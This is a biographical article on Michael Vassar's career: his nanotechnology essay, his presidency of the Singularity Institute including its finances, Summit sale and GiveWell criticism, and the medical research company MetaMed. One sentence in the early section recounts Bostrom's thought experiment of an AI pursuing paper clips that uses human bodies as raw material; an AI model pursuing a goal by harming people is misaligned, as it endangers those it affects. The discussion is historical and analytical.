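# Michael Vassar's career: nanotechnology, the Singularity Institute, MetaMed and later commentary

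## Education, early jobs and arrival in the transhumanist scene, to 2008

Michael Vassar is an American entrepreneur and futurist. From 2009 until January 2012 he was president of the Singularity Institute, one of the first organisations to work on the dangers of advanced AI. He then co-founded MetaMed, which sold medical research reports written for individual clients. His career is of interest largely because he belonged to the small circle of people who worried about AI in the 2000s. He came to that circle through nanotechnology.

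That circle overlapped with transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to extend human lifespan and abilities. Many transhumanists put their hopes in molecular nanotechnology, a proposal to build products atom by atom with molecular machines. K. Eric Drexler had described it in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Nobody has built such machines. If they worked, they could bring cheap goods and new medicine, but also new weapons, and some of the people who hoped for the benefits began to study existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

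The Singularity Institute, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, came out of the same scene. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded it in 2000, aged twenty, with support from people he had met at the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology think tank in Palo Alto (Frank 2015, *Come With Us If You Want to Live*, Harper's Magazine). Yudkowsky worried that an AI able to rewrite its own code might quickly become far more capable than people. To show how such an AI could be dangerous without being hostile, Frank used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI whose top goal is to make paper clips and which ends up using human bodies as raw material. Yudkowsky's answer was "Friendly AI", a highly capable AI designed to have goals that are good for people. From 2006 he also wrote long series of blog posts about reasoning more clearly,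 and the readers who gathered around the blogs Overcoming Bias and, from 2009, Less Wrong became the rationalist community.

### Education and jobs

Nearly everything on record about Vassar's first thirty years comes from Vassar himself or from people close to him. The fullest account in his own words is *Introducing Myself*, a February 2009 letter on MIRI's website that introduced him to the institute's supporters as its new president. He wrote that he had an undergraduate degree in biochemistry, from a university he did not name, and a Master of Business Administration from Drexel University. He said he had also worked in several laboratories and at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, served in Kazakhstan with the Peace Corps, the US volunteer programme, and held a role at Aon, an insurance firm. He was leaving his post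 as "Founder and Chief Strategist" of SirGroovy.com, a music-licensing company. He gave no dates for these positions or degrees. Someone has edited the letter since, because it uses the name MIRI, which the institute took four years later.

The Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit that promotes defences against existential risks, has an entry titled *Michael Vassar* on its advisory-board pages. According to the entry, Vassar went to Penn State at 16 to study biochemistry, worked in several "bio-labs" and then did soft lithography at NIST. Soft lithography is a way of printing very small patterns with a flexible stamp. This work is the closest he is known to have come to practical nanotechnology, though it is far from building things atom by atom.

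The entry is undated, but it mentions the summer of 2007 and describes Vassar as still at Sir Groovy, so it was probably posted between then and early 2009. It is hardly an independent source, since Wikipedia's *Lifeboat Foundation* listed Vassar as the foundation's Director of Long-term Strategy in October 2006. Some of the entry's details, such as his having been a transhumanist since reading a book on genetics at age seven, can only have come from him.

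Frank's account is the closest to an independent one. He met Vassar at a conference in New York in June 2013 and wrote that Vassar started college at seventeen. He also wrote that before Sir Groovy, Vassar had taught, served in the Peace Corps, done actuarial work and held a job "in nanotech". The actuarial work may be the job at Aon, and "nanotech" may be NIST. Frank gave no source for these facts, which most likely came from Vassar. He gave Vassar's age as thirty-four, so both versions of when Vassar started college, which differ by a year, point to the mid-1990s.

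A larger conflict concerns the university. LittleSis, a database of people and their affiliations, lists the University of Pennsylvania, a private university, while the Lifeboat entry lists Penn State, a public one. Penn State is the better guess, because LittleSis gives no dates or evidence and people often confuse the two names, but this is only a judgment about which secondary account to trust. No record from a university, an employer or the Peace Corps has been found to settle this point or confirm the rest. The claims are ordinary and the accounts mostly agree, but their agreement is weaker evidence because they probably all go back to Vassar himself.

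Sir Groovy is the exception, because a trade publication's profile of it, MediaVillage's *Emerging Company Profile*, at least confirms that the company existed. Sir Groovy ran a search engine for music rights, with "patent-pending algorithmic artificial intelligence", which helped television networks, studios and producers find and license songs from independent labels instead of costlier major-label music. The profile names Vic Sarjoo as chief executive. This is compatible with Vassar's title of founder and chief strategist, but it doesn't show whether Vassar was the only founder or how much of the company he ran.

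### From nanotechnology to AI

According to the Lifeboat entry, Vassar discovered organised transhumanism and molecular nanotechnology soon after he arrived at Penn State. In his 2009 letter he said he had been interested in the safety of new technology for more than a decade, which is consistent with the entry. He took part in the Transvision and Foresight conferences, the SL4 mailing list and Overcoming Bias, and joined a task force of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a group concerned with the social effects of molecular manufacturing.

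According to the Lifeboat entry, Vassar began to study society after the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a US federal research programme that began around 2000, "was stolen". This presumably refers to the complaint by Drexler's supporters that the initiative's money went to conventional chemistry and materials science. Vassar turned next to economics, and then went to business school.

Vassar combined the two interests in his task force essay *Corporate Cornucopia*, which the journal *Nanotechnology Perceptions* published in May 2006. It is about a hypothetical company that builds the first nanofactory, a machine that makes products from molecules up and can make more nanofactories.

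Vassar wrote that nanofactories would quickly yield cheap and superior replacements for most durable goods, many other goods, all existing utilities and some services. He expected them to cost relatively little to develop and to bring a huge return, which made molecular nanotechnology, in his words, "the largest commercial opportunity of all time".

He then argued that the developer would keep a good deal less than all of that value, because the technology would be so powerful. A nanofactory would be easy to copy, and a stolen one could make others. Governments would demand it or take it for its military uses. The sudden change would hurt existing industries with political influence. He also saw reasons beyond profit to restrict the technology, since it might affect the risks of terrorism, war and human extinction.

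Vassar concluded from this that development would be slower than a simple investment calculation suggests. That calculation discounts the value a project would create for risk and the years of waiting, then compares the result with the cost, as if the developer would receive all of the value. To use invented numbers, a project that creates a trillion dollars of value is worth only ten billion to a firm that can keep one per cent. Firms would therefore invest less than the total value suggests. Vassar still thought it highly probable that a company would develop the technology before a government did, because in his view nearly all important recent technologies had commercial origins.

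Most of the essay is about how such a company could keep its gains. Vassar argued that because high prices would attract competitors and low ones might provoke antitrust action, the firm should keep prices fairly low and make its costs look enormous. For instance, it could continue to spend borrowed money publicly on nanofactory research after it already had nanofactories, while selling diamonds, somewhat faster computers and carbon nanotubes as supposed by-products. The research would keep the world's experts busy, and the loans would give lenders a stake in the firm's survival. The firm should not patent the nanofactory, because other countries and criminal groups would copy the design, but it could patent components to delay rivals by some months. Vassar suggested guarding against theft by governments with machines that destroy themselves and a staff in which nobody knows the whole process.

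He addressed political opposition with an economic argument. The firm's first big product might be fuel made from seawater, sunlight and carbon dioxide on floating platforms. Since oil sells on a world market, a country that refused the new fuel would still buy from the same pool at the same price, and a boycott would fail unless nearly everybody joined it.

Vassar presented all this as what a rational, profit-seeking developer would do, not as a plan he was recommending. It involves deceiving lenders, competitors and the public for years. He also considered an open alternative in which the firm shares its technology with a few partners who understand the dangers, "especially the critical dangers of uncontrolled AI and unstable arms races".

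Vassar assumed that nanofactories would be developed within twenty years, but that period ended in May 2026 without one. It is a little unfair to judge this as a forecast, because he stipulated the date to have a scenario to analyse. Development has indeed been slower than the potential rewards would suggest, but the obvious explanation is that the engineering is far harder and more expensive than he supposed. If so, the slowness is no evidence for his theory about captured value. He also assumed that the more powerful applications, including AI, would take some time to emerge even once nanofactories existed. Capable AI has instead arrived before nanofactories.

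His case for commercial development has a different weakness. He wrote that government research programmes of the previous thirty years had tended to fail almost totally. Yet a few pages later he proposed fitting products with GPS locators that would switch them off outside their licensed region. The US Department of Defense developed GPS during those same thirty years.

To show how a first mover could use up a whole market, Vassar imagined a powder of tiny fuel cells that would burn glucose in the bloodstream and take off one to two pounds of weight a day. A pound of body fat holds about 3,500 kilocalories, so the powder would have to release roughly 170 to 340 watts around the clock, about two to four times the heat a resting body gives off. A person might survive that in a cool room, but the powder would not be the trivial product the essay needs as an example of an easy early sale.

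Vassar's argument is also in tension with itself, because a company that could hide its success, buy influence and outlast boycotts, as he describes, would capture a large share of the value. That would weaken the reason for expecting slow development. He can't easily reply that few real companies would be so clever, because he assumed at the outset that the developers would be "highly rational and informed". His most defensible point, which does not depend on nanotechnology, is that a technology's value to the world is a poor guide to anyone's incentive to build it.

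### Nanoshield

In the same year Vassar wrote a proposal for the Lifeboat Foundation with Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher known for designs of medical nanorobots. It concerned defence against what Drexler had named "gray goo", self-replicating nanorobots that, loose in the environment, might convert living matter across the whole planet into copies of themselves. Freitas had analysed this danger in a 2000 paper, *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, using "ecophagy" to mean the eating of the ecosphere. The proposal, on the Lifeboat Foundation's programme page, nonetheless opens with biological weapons and emergent disease as the most immediate danger, and refers readers to a separate plan for those.

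The Lifeboat Foundation opened a fund for the programme in January 2008. In *Launch of NanoShield Fund* (2008), its spokesman conceded that the fund would not pay for some of the larger defences under discussion, "massive utility fog curtains or orbiting laser platforms", in the near future. The money was to go to a study by Freitas, budgeted at $30,000.

That study put the threat itself in doubt. In *A Proposal to Evaluate the Possibility of "Thermal Censorship" of the Existential Ecophagic Risk*, Freitas wrote that his calculations indicated that the reactions for building diamond structures atom by atom work very reliably at about 80 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. At room temperature, competing reactions might put atoms in the wrong place. A microscopic robot has no space for spare production lines or for checking each step, so enough errors would stop it from reproducing.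 A desktop nanofactory could avoid this by containing a refrigerator. If Freitas was right, the company in *Corporate Cornucopia* could still exist, but the runaway replicators that Nanoshield was meant to stop would be much less of a danger.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson turned down a seat on the foundation's scientific board and published his reply. In *Missing the boat*, he wrote that he was sceptical of predictions about specific future technologies, especially the sort a science-fiction writer would imagine, such as self-replicating nanorobots.

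### Views on AI and society, and the 2007 grant

By then Vassar's attention had moved towards AI. In the Lifeboat entry he is worried about "Unfriendly AI" and supports the Singularity Institute's Friendly AI proposal, but is "concerned about the realism of this approach". The entry does not give his reasons. He therefore had public doubts about the institute's central idea shortly before he began running it.

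In the same entry, Vassar wrote that he had concluded that the world since the First World War, viewed as a single collective intelligence, was dying, and that important progress would have to come from small groups of individuals. He gave no argument for this, but it fits the 2006 essay, in which governments mostly fail and a single company, perhaps with a few trusted partners, handles the most dangerous technology in history. It also suggests why he might have thought an institute with a handful of staff was a sensible place to work.

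Vassar's first known contribution to the Singularity Institute was to its fundraising. Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (10 May 2007) reported that Peter Thiel, the co-founder of PayPal, was backing a $400,000 matching challenge, a drive in which large donors promise to match public donations. The money was for long-term research into safe self-improving systems. In his letter to supporters, Vassar later claimed "a major role in arranging matching funds" for the challenge. According to the Lifeboat entry, he raised a $200,000 challenge grant in the summer of 2007.

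The two sums may describe the same fundraising drive. Perhaps $400,000 was the total, half from the public and half from the matching donors, or Vassar found half of the matching money. The institute's announcement, which Fight Aging! quoted in *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition*, thanks its "matching fund donors" in the plural, so Thiel was probably not the only one and Vassar's version could be right. Neither Vassar's letter nor the Lifeboat entry identifies the donors he brought in. Vassar was still working at Sir Groovy and living in New York, where he had started a local rationalist community in 2006–2007, and he did not take over the institute until early 2009.

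## President of the Singularity Institute, 2009 to 2012

Vassar took over the Singularity Institute from Tyler Emerson early in 2009. It was small, with a handful of employees and an income of about $630,000 that year. His three years there are much better documented than his earlier life, because the institute published plans and newsletters, filed tax returns and answered questions from possible donors. However, most of the praise for him comes from colleagues.

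### The aims of 2009

In his introductory letter on MIRI's website, Vassar promised that the institute would build on the Singularity Summit, its annual public conference, and do more research. He wanted more publications on the safety of advanced AI, like the two chapters Yudkowsky had written for the Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, and better reports to supporters about research in progress. He planned to recruit research fellows and give grants to outside scholars, citing the example of Shane Legg, who had won an academic prize from the institute's Canadian branch for "Machine Super-Intelligence".

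Two projects were already under way. One was software for combining a person's judgments about future technologies and finding contradictions among them. For example, someone might put the chance of human-level AI by 2050 at one half, but the chance that computers will be powerful enough for it by then at only one third. These can't both be right, so the user would have to revise one. The other project was a survey of experts inside and outside universities on when advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be.

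The software was finished. The four people Vassar named as its developers presented a related paper, with one other author, at a European philosophy and computing conference in July 2009. The institute put the tool online as a website called The Uncertain Future.

The survey is harder to trace. The closest match is a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, which the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) announced. They analysed 257 predictions about AI that the institute's researchers had found in the literature, 95 of which were about when it would arrive. The study did not survey anyone, and it came out after Vassar had left. The newsletter now carries a warning that the findings rest on an error in the dataset.

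There is also no sign that the institute gave an outside scholar the kind of grant Vassar had in mind. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011), which opens with a letter from him, lists large research prizes and places for visiting professors only among the things the institute would do if its fundraising grew by $500,000. Legg co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010 without such a grant, and spoke at that year's Summit.

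The record on publications is mixed. *SIAI* (2011), an analysis of what was then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence by a Less Wrong member with no ties to it, lists five papers and about as many talks among the institute's output for 2009. Four of the papers were for philosophy and computing conferences. Their subjects included arms control and machine ethics, so the institute was at least working on the questions Vassar had promised to pursue.

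Little of this work went through peer review, however. In MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, who succeeded Vassar, wrote that the institute had more peer-reviewed publications in 2012 than in all past years combined, though he admitted that some of them had slipped into 2013. Muehlhauser had a reason to make 2012 look good, since it was his own first year. His comparison also covers the eight years before Vassar arrived, so Vassar inherited a thin record. But Vassar had promised to improve it, and by Muehlhauser's count the institute had fewer peer-reviewed publications in Vassar's three years than in the year after.

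### The Singularity Summit and its sale

Vassar came closer to achieving the letter's aim for the Summit than any of its other aims. The institute held the first Summit at Stanford in 2006 and began charging for registration and accepting sponsors in 2008. According to *SIAI*, it made its first surplus in 2010. Vassar wrote in his letter in the 2011 plan that about 1,000 people attended the Summit each year and that *TIME*, *The New York Times* and other large outlets covered it.

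Singularity University, a Silicon Valley organisation that taught courses on new technology, approached the institute in late 2011 about buying the Summit, and the deal closed in December 2012. Muehlhauser gave Vassar much of the credit in an appreciation in the January 2013 newsletter, comparing the sale to "a successful exit", when a founder sells their company. The same newsletter has a second appreciation, for Amy Willey, the institute's chief operating officer, who organised the Summits from 2010 to 2012. Muehlhauser called her the other person chiefly responsible for the event's quality. Vassar had left before the 2012 Summit and the closing of the sale.

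The price is not public. Data that the news organisation ProPublica extracts from non-profits' tax returns show that the institute had no income from selling assets in 2010 or 2011, then $332,324 in 2012 and $365,806 in 2013. Much of this is presumably from the sale of the Summit, paid for in instalments, but the data do not identify the assets, so the total of about $700,000 is at best a rough guide to the price. Most of the proceeds went into a separate fund for Friendly AI researchers. As part of the deal, the institute agreed to change its name to avoid confusion with the buyer's.

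The Summit may not have done much for AI safety. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a donor to the institute, defended it as a place to discuss and spread the institute's ideas, in an exchange with Holden Karnofsky that GiveWell (2011) published. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had already told the institute's staff that many impressive people spoke at the Summit but few explicitly endorsed the institute's mission. His point seems fair. A conference with a thousand visitors and famous speakers is evidence of interest in the future of technology, but much weaker evidence that the speakers thought the institute could make AI safe.

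### Money and the 2009 theft

The institute's tax filing for 2009 shows $432,139 in gifts and $194,686 from the Summit. The institute paid Vassar $52,083 and Yudkowsky $95,550, which Yudkowsky said included an extra month's pay because of a payroll error. The gifts and Summit income total slightly less than the $631,794 in gross receipts that Willey later reported to GiveWell.

The filing also reports a theft of $118,803, almost a fifth of the year's receipts. The institute said a contractor with access to its accounts had taken the money. A police notice put the loss at only $51,000, and nothing explains the difference. The institute pressed criminal charges but as of 2011 had recovered little of the money. According to a comment under *SIAI*, board members could by then check the bank accounts online at any time and went through the transactions every month. The board had largely changed,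 and consisted of Vassar, Yudkowsky and three major donors.

It is unclear how much Vassar was to blame. He was responsible for managing the institute when it discovered the theft, and its controls were plainly weak if one contractor could take so much. But he had been in charge for less than a year, and it isn't known who gave the contractor access or when the theft began.

The most detailed account of the budget comes from Holden Karnofsky's February 2011 interview with Jasen Murray, who ran the institute's visiting fellows programme, and some of his colleagues. They put total expenses at around $500,000 a year. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000, Vassar $60,000, Willey $50,000 and the researcher Anna Salamon $36,000. The fellows cost about $15,000 a month, which would be more than a third of total expenses over a full year. Income over the previous year had been between $500,000 and $700,000,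 of which Peter Thiel had given $250,000, or between a third and a half.

These were rough estimates, and Karnofsky published them as such. The tax filing for 2010 shows expenses of $644,669. The staff may have left out the Summit, which roughly paid for itself. Subtracting an amount equal to the Summit's 2010 income leaves spending of about $486,000.

The table uses the 2009 filing and Willey's total for that year, and ProPublica's figures for later years. Programme income comes mainly from the Summit.

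| Year | Gifts | Programme income | Total income | Expenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $432,139 | $194,686 | $631,794 | no extracted figure |
| 2010 | $756,002 | $158,891 | $914,898 | $644,669 |
| 2011 | $664,211 | $282,134 | $946,356 | $955,744 |
| 2012 | $1,006,055 | $295,086 | $1,633,946 | $1,314,099 |

Muehlhauser wrote in his appreciation that Vassar had managed "to nearly double" the budget from 2009 to 2011. Income rose by only 50 per cent, but spending may have nearly doubled. It reached $955,744 in 2011, so the claim would hold if the institute had spent about $500,000 in 2009. That is plausible, because *SIAI* lists 2009 as a year of surplus, but ProPublica's data do not go back far enough to confirm it. Even 50 per cent was substantial growth for a charity with such an unusual purpose, though nearly all of it came in 2010. Gifts fell by 12 per cent in 2011, and the institute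 spent slightly more than it took in.

In 2012, the first year after Vassar left, gifts rose by 51 per cent, about as much as they had in the two years from 2009 to 2011. Better management under Muehlhauser deserves only part of the credit, since many of the donors had probably come in through the Summit and the community that Vassar had helped to build.

### A movement in person

Muehlhauser thought this community might be Vassar's most important contribution. He said Vassar had created "a street-level movement where before there were mostly just internet discussions". The movement began with Vassar's New York group, which by January 2013 was the largest centre of Less Wrong and institute activity outside the San Francisco Bay Area. Willey, Murray and the researcher Carl Shulman were early members of the group who later worked for the institute.

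Vassar set up the Visiting Fellows program in the Bay Area with Salamon and Shulman in 2009. It brought students and other young people to live and work alongside the institute's staff, usually for a few months. All the fellows got room and board, and a few also received $1,500 a month. In early 2011, according to Karnofsky's notes, they were trying to model what it would mean for an AI to be friendly. They also worked on decision theory and on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people have seen no sign of other civilisations in a universe that seems to have room for many.

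The programme was partly for research and partly for recruitment. Peter de Blanc, a fellow, wrote one of the 2009 papers, on whether expected-utility calculations give a finite answer for a very general kind of AI. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, an introduction to the institute's case by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, lists Shulman, Steven Kaas and Tom McCabe as co-authors and fellows. The staff told Karnofsky that the fellows had "almost paid for" themselves through donations. This may be true, but the notes contain no figures to support it, and it is hard to know which donations would have come anyway.

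The original fellowship programme ended in March 2011, and the institute ran a "Rationality Boot Camp" that summer instead. When the institute revived the fellowships in January 2012, it took only one or two people at a time. The change suggests that the new leadership thought hosting many fellows at once was not worthwhile, though it could also mean that the programme had achieved its purpose. In December 2012 Muehlhauser wrote that the institute had spent its first twelve years largely on building a movement and now had enough supporters to turn to research.

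Vassar also sought out academics. Muehlhauser said Vassar had built relationships with the philosopher David Chalmers, the psychologist Gary Marcus and the physicist Max Tegmark. Chalmers and Marcus spoke at the Summit in 2009 and Tegmark in 2011. Chalmers then wrote two papers on the singularity, by which he meant a rapid growth in intelligence as machines design better machines. He said academics had mostly ignored the subject and left it to internet forums, popular books and workshops, including the institute's. Muehlhauser thought Chalmers's papers introduced the subject to mainstream philosophers.

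The dates fit the claim that the Summit brought Chalmers to the subject, and the institute's 2011 plan listed him among the speakers who later produced important work. There is no record of what Vassar personally did to win him over, and the appreciation as a whole has the same problem. It is a letter of thanks in a newsletter that also asks for donations, and Vassar still sat on the board that oversaw Muehlhauser, who therefore had no reason to mention failures. The names and dates Muehlhauser gave mostly hold up, but his judgments about what Vassar caused need more support than he offered.

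### Criticism from GiveWell

Karnofsky had talked to Vassar before interviewing the staff. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), he wrote that he saw a strong overlap between GiveWell's values and those of the institute's supporters, and counted Vassar among the people who thought critically about how to do as much good as possible. He agreed that AI carried enormous risks but did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for donors.

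The interview in February 2011 did not change Karnofsky's mind. He told the staff that he saw few impressive achievements, such as patents, commercially useful inventions or publications outside philosophy. He argued that if the institute's people had rare insight, they should be able to turn it into something outsiders could recognise. The staff accepted that this was a fair view for an outsider. They said they had changed direction several times, citing Flare, a programming language that Yudkowsky had begun and abandoned. They were less sure about patents and products, because publishing general methods for building AI might help somebody build a dangerous one.

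The staff also said they had no immediate plans for more money, except possibly for a project of Vassar's. He was working on a "Persistent Problems Group", a panel of well-known experts who would make sense of the research on practical but confusing subjects such as nutrition. The panel was meant to be useful in itself and to show that some people are better than others at making sense of the world. Murray understood that it would also do experiments, with young scientists working full time, free of teaching and grant applications.

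The plan would have met Karnofsky's demand for visible achievements. It also had little to do with AI, and the staff said that Vassar wanted the institute to organise good thinkers around important problems in other fields as well. By early 2011, the president's main project might not have belonged in the institute. The project resembled the medical research company he left to start later that year.

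Karnofsky published his full criticism, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, in May 2012, after Vassar had left. He asked whether the institute was an organisation worth betting on, and cited the theft as part of his case (Karnofsky, 2012). Muehlhauser, who had read a draft, replied that the complaints were either correct, "especially re: past organizational competence", or incorrect but not yet answered in clear writing. He added in a comment under the post that the institute was going through comprehensive changes. Karnofsky had a generally positive impression of the new leadership.

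Part of this dispute has nothing to do with Vassar. Karnofsky argued that the institute had neglected "tool AI", meaning software that gives people information and leaves the decisions to them, as a safer alternative to AI that acts on its own. He was disagreeing with Yudkowsky's theory, which predated Vassar's presidency, as did Flare. Muehlhauser's remark about past competence is more damaging to Vassar, who had led the institute for most of the period that Karnofsky had observed. But Muehlhauser did not name Vassar, and "past" could refer to any of the institute's first eleven years.

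According to the January 2013 MIRI newsletter, the institute did not build its first comprehensive donor database, start a regular newsletter, adopt standard management and accounting practices, or begin tracking the costs and expected benefits of all its major projects until 2012. Vassar had promised better communication with supporters in 2009, so starting the newsletter so late was a failure by his own standard.

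He knew about these problems. The Singularity Institute plan of August 2011 mentions "recurring cash-flow pinches" over payroll and the rent of event spaces. It calls for job descriptions, work logs, a conflict-of-interest policy and an audit by an independent accountant. Some of the reforms Muehlhauser carried out were therefore already policy while Vassar was president, although the plan does not show who pushed for them. The audit evidently took longer. In a comment under Muehlhauser's *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (July 2012), a reader wrote that a friend who studied accounting had looked for an outside audit, found none and would not donate without one.

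### The handover

Vassar's departure took several months. After the October 2011 Summit he moved on to help found the company that became MetaMed, and in November the institute appointed Muehlhauser executive director. MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, January 2012* (2012) records that Vassar "officially left his role" as president that month.

He stayed on the board for some years. ProPublica's data list him as an unpaid director in the 2014 filing but not the 2015 one. Such filings include people who left during the year, as Muehlhauser's 2015 entry shows, so Vassar had probably left by the end of 2014.

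## MetaMed, 2012 to 2015

MetaMed, like the expert panel Vassar had planned at the Singularity Institute, was based on the assumption that good reasoners could make better sense of confusing research than the people who normally used it. Its reports cost thousands of dollars each, and the company lasted about three years. Most press coverage of MetaMed dates from 2013 and repeats what its founders told journalists. Colleagues wrote franker accounts after it closed.

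### From idea to launch

Vassar told VentureBeat, a technology news site, that he thought of MetaMed while he was president of the Singularity Institute and Steve Jobs had pancreatic cancer. He imagined Jobs bringing together Nobel Prize-winning scientists and doctors from around the world to consider his case. MetaMed tried to offer its clients something similar.

MetaMed has other origin stories. According to Pogorelc, in *MetaMed Offers You a Team of Expert Research Physicians*, Vassar got the idea from working with outstanding scientists at the institute, whom he thought society underused. Yudkowsky announced the company on Less Wrong in *MetaMed* (2013), where he traced it partly to a woman who had lost a fingertip. Her hospital could do nothing, so she read the literature until she found an experimental therapy that regrew it. In *Personalized Medicine For Real*, Sarah Constantin, a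 member of the founding team, recalled similar patients, including the physicist Leo Szilard, who designed a course of radiation for his own bladder cancer. These accounts are compatible, since the company's several founders could have had different inspirations. But the patient stories are all successes, and they leave out patients who read just as much and found nothing.

The company seems to have had two earlier names. When the Singularity Institute announced Vassar's departure in December 2011, it called the new company Personalized Medicine (*A Brief Summary of Recent Happenings at the Singularity Institute* (2011)). A year later, the institute placed him at "Panacea Research", and in a January 2013 newsletter MIRI wrote that he had resigned to join Panacea more than a year before. Both names are tied to the same departure, and MetaMed launched seven weeks after that newsletter. All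 three names almost certainly refer to one venture, though nobody involved seems to have said so outright. When a Less Wrong reader asked whether MetaMed continued "the vanished company Personalized Medicine", the only answer was that companies often change their names before a launch.

Pogorelc dates the formal start to August 2012, with a $500,000 seed investment from Peter Thiel, who had also been a major donor to the institute. The company launched publicly on 1 March 2013. The Next Web's *Peter Thiel-backed MetaMed thinks you should have your own on-demand medical research* (2013) describes the $500,000 as a funding round "led by" Thiel, so some of the money may have come from others. It was not much for a team of roughly twenty, about $25,000 each. Unless many of them worked part-time or the founders put in more, the company needed paying clients quickly.

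Journalists differed on who was in charge. The Next Web named Jaan Tallinn, the Skype engineer who had defended the Singularity Summit to GiveWell, as the company's leader, while Pogorelc wrote that Vassar was "spearheading" it. MetaMed's *About* page lists Tallinn as chairman, Zvi Mowshowitz as chief executive, Vassar as chief science officer and Alyssa Vance as president. Vassar supplied the idea and did much of the talking to the press, but Mowshowitz held the top executive post. Yudkowsky wrote in his announcement that Tallinn was also chief technology officer. Mowshowitz had a mathematics degree and was a former champion of the card game Magic: The Gathering. Constantin, a doctoral student in mathematics at Yale, was vice president of research and analytics, and Nevin Freeman was another co-founder.

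The staff page credits Vassar with extensive experience in molecular biology and genetics. His biochemistry degree and early laboratory jobs, of unknown length, provide little support for this claim.

### The service

Pogorelc gives the fullest description of what a client bought. The client first talked to a case manager, and MetaMed found a doctor for anyone who didn't already have one they liked. The company then collected the client's medical records and worked out with the client which questions to research. Researchers searched original studies and reviews, checking for funding bias, where a sponsor's interests influence the results, and publication bias, where studies that find no effect go unpublished. They sometimes suggested a genetic or blood test to narrow the question, and for a very complex case they might design an experiment.

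After about two weeks, the client received a report of around ten pages that set out the treatment options and the evidence for them, written for patient and doctor to read together. A medical consultation followed, and Yudkowsky wrote that MetaMed would refer clients to a cooperative doctor who could carry out the therapies it found. The company also offered to assess diagnostic tests, including how likely a positive result was to be right. Vassar told VentureBeat that the researchers tried to work out "what the global opinion is" and did not simply accept the dominant position in the literature.

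The reported prices vary widely, but most of them fit an hourly rate. VentureBeat gives about $200 an hour for a senior researcher and $400 for a doctor. The Next Web's figure of roughly $5,000 for 24 hours of research comes to $208 an hour. Frank reported in *Harper's* that a literature review cost $25,000 and a personalised study a few hundred thousand. At $200 an hour, $25,000 buys 125 hours, or about three weeks of one person's work. Frank's article appeared in January 2015, and Mowshowitz has said that the company ended up charging far more than it did at first, so the $25,000 may also be a later price.

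WBUR's radio item *A New Kind Of Second Opinion* (2013) gives the average cost that fits worst with the other figures, $3,000 to $5,000. It put the highest bill at $250,000. Basic reports started at $5,000, so the average client can hardly have paid less, unless many used the trial service or the financial aid that MetaMed advertised. The $250,000 bill also makes an average as low as $5,000 unlikely. If every other client had paid $3,000, the company would have needed about 124 clients to bring the average down to $5,000, and Mowshowitz has spoken of some forty cases in a little over a year. The radio figure is probably a typical small bill.

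### An example of the reasoning

Yudkowsky opens his announcement by claiming that 85 per cent of doctors can't solve simple word problems in Bayesian probability, the mathematics of revising beliefs based on evidence. The following example of such a problem does not come from a MetaMed report.

Suppose 1 per cent of people have a disease. A test detects it in 80 per cent of those who have it, and wrongly gives a positive result for 9.6 per cent of those who don't. Among 10,000 people, 100 have the disease and 80 of them test positive. Of the 9,900 healthy people, about 950 also test positive. Someone who tests positive therefore has an 80 in 1,030 chance of having the disease, or about 7.8 per cent. Many people guess about 80 per cent, because they confuse the chance that a sick person tests positive with the chance that a person who tests positive is sick.

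A patient's history can greatly change the probability of disease after a positive test. If symptoms and family history put the chance at 10 per cent before the test, the same positive result raises it to about 48 per cent. For the original patient, a second positive result would raise the chance from 7.8 per cent to about 41 per cent, if the two tests' errors are independent. This is a reasonable argument for having someone numerate review a patient's whole file.

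It is a weaker argument for paying that person $200 an hour. As one reader pointed out under Yudkowsky's post, test manufacturers or hospitals could tell doctors how likely the disease is after a positive result, with separate figures for, say, mothers of different ages. Others replied that doctors know things about a patient that no table covers, and that patients often have several tests. Still, a simple calculator would deal with much of the problem. The hard part is finding trustworthy numbers to put into it, and Yudkowsky's own list of citations includes a report that nobody could replicate 90 per cent of a set of preclinical cancer studies. Another reader asked how MetaMed could tell which findings were false without repeating the experiments. A careful reader can spot bad statistics and missing controls but won't always notice when a well-written study is wrong.

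### Vassar's case against medicine

Vassar thought that doctors were expected to do two jobs. He wanted them to become more caring and patient-focused while scientists took over the critical analysis. He told Pogorelc that doctors would still be necessary but would not decide on diagnoses and treatments. The host of Medsider, a medical technology podcast, read Mowshowitz a remark in which Vassar said that doctors had once been experts but now resembled "factory workers", seeing a patient every 8 to 11 minutes and applying a standard solution. Vassar also told VentureBeat that there were few good doctors and that some cities had none. He hoped to "humiliate" the system into improving by selling something that worked better.

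He supported this with statistics, some of which are questionable. He told VentureBeat that primary care visits averaged 11 minutes and that this had not changed since the 1930s. That weakens his complaint that doctors had gradually been crowded into factory work, since visits would not have become shorter. The 11-minute figure is also doubtful, because doctors in US surveys from the 2000s reported averages closer to 20 minutes, though they may have overstated their own time.

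Vassar also said that cancer death rates had fallen by less than 5 per cent in 40 years. The US rate, adjusted for the ageing of the population, fell by about 14 per cent between 1975 and 2010. That is still disappointing after decades of research, so his point still holds, though less strongly. His third figure, that doctors miss over 30 per cent of fatal illnesses, is hard to assess without knowing which deaths it covers. Autopsies reveal many missed diagnoses, but hospitals tend to perform them on puzzling cases, where mistakes are more likely.

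His boldest claim was that it seemed "very possible to add 10 or 20 years of healthy life expectancy" to somebody who gathered all the relevant data. He gave no evidence for it. Demographers have estimated that eliminating cancer would add only about three years to average life expectancy. A patient with a curable disease that everyone had missed could gain far more, but Vassar would have needed to show that such patients were common.

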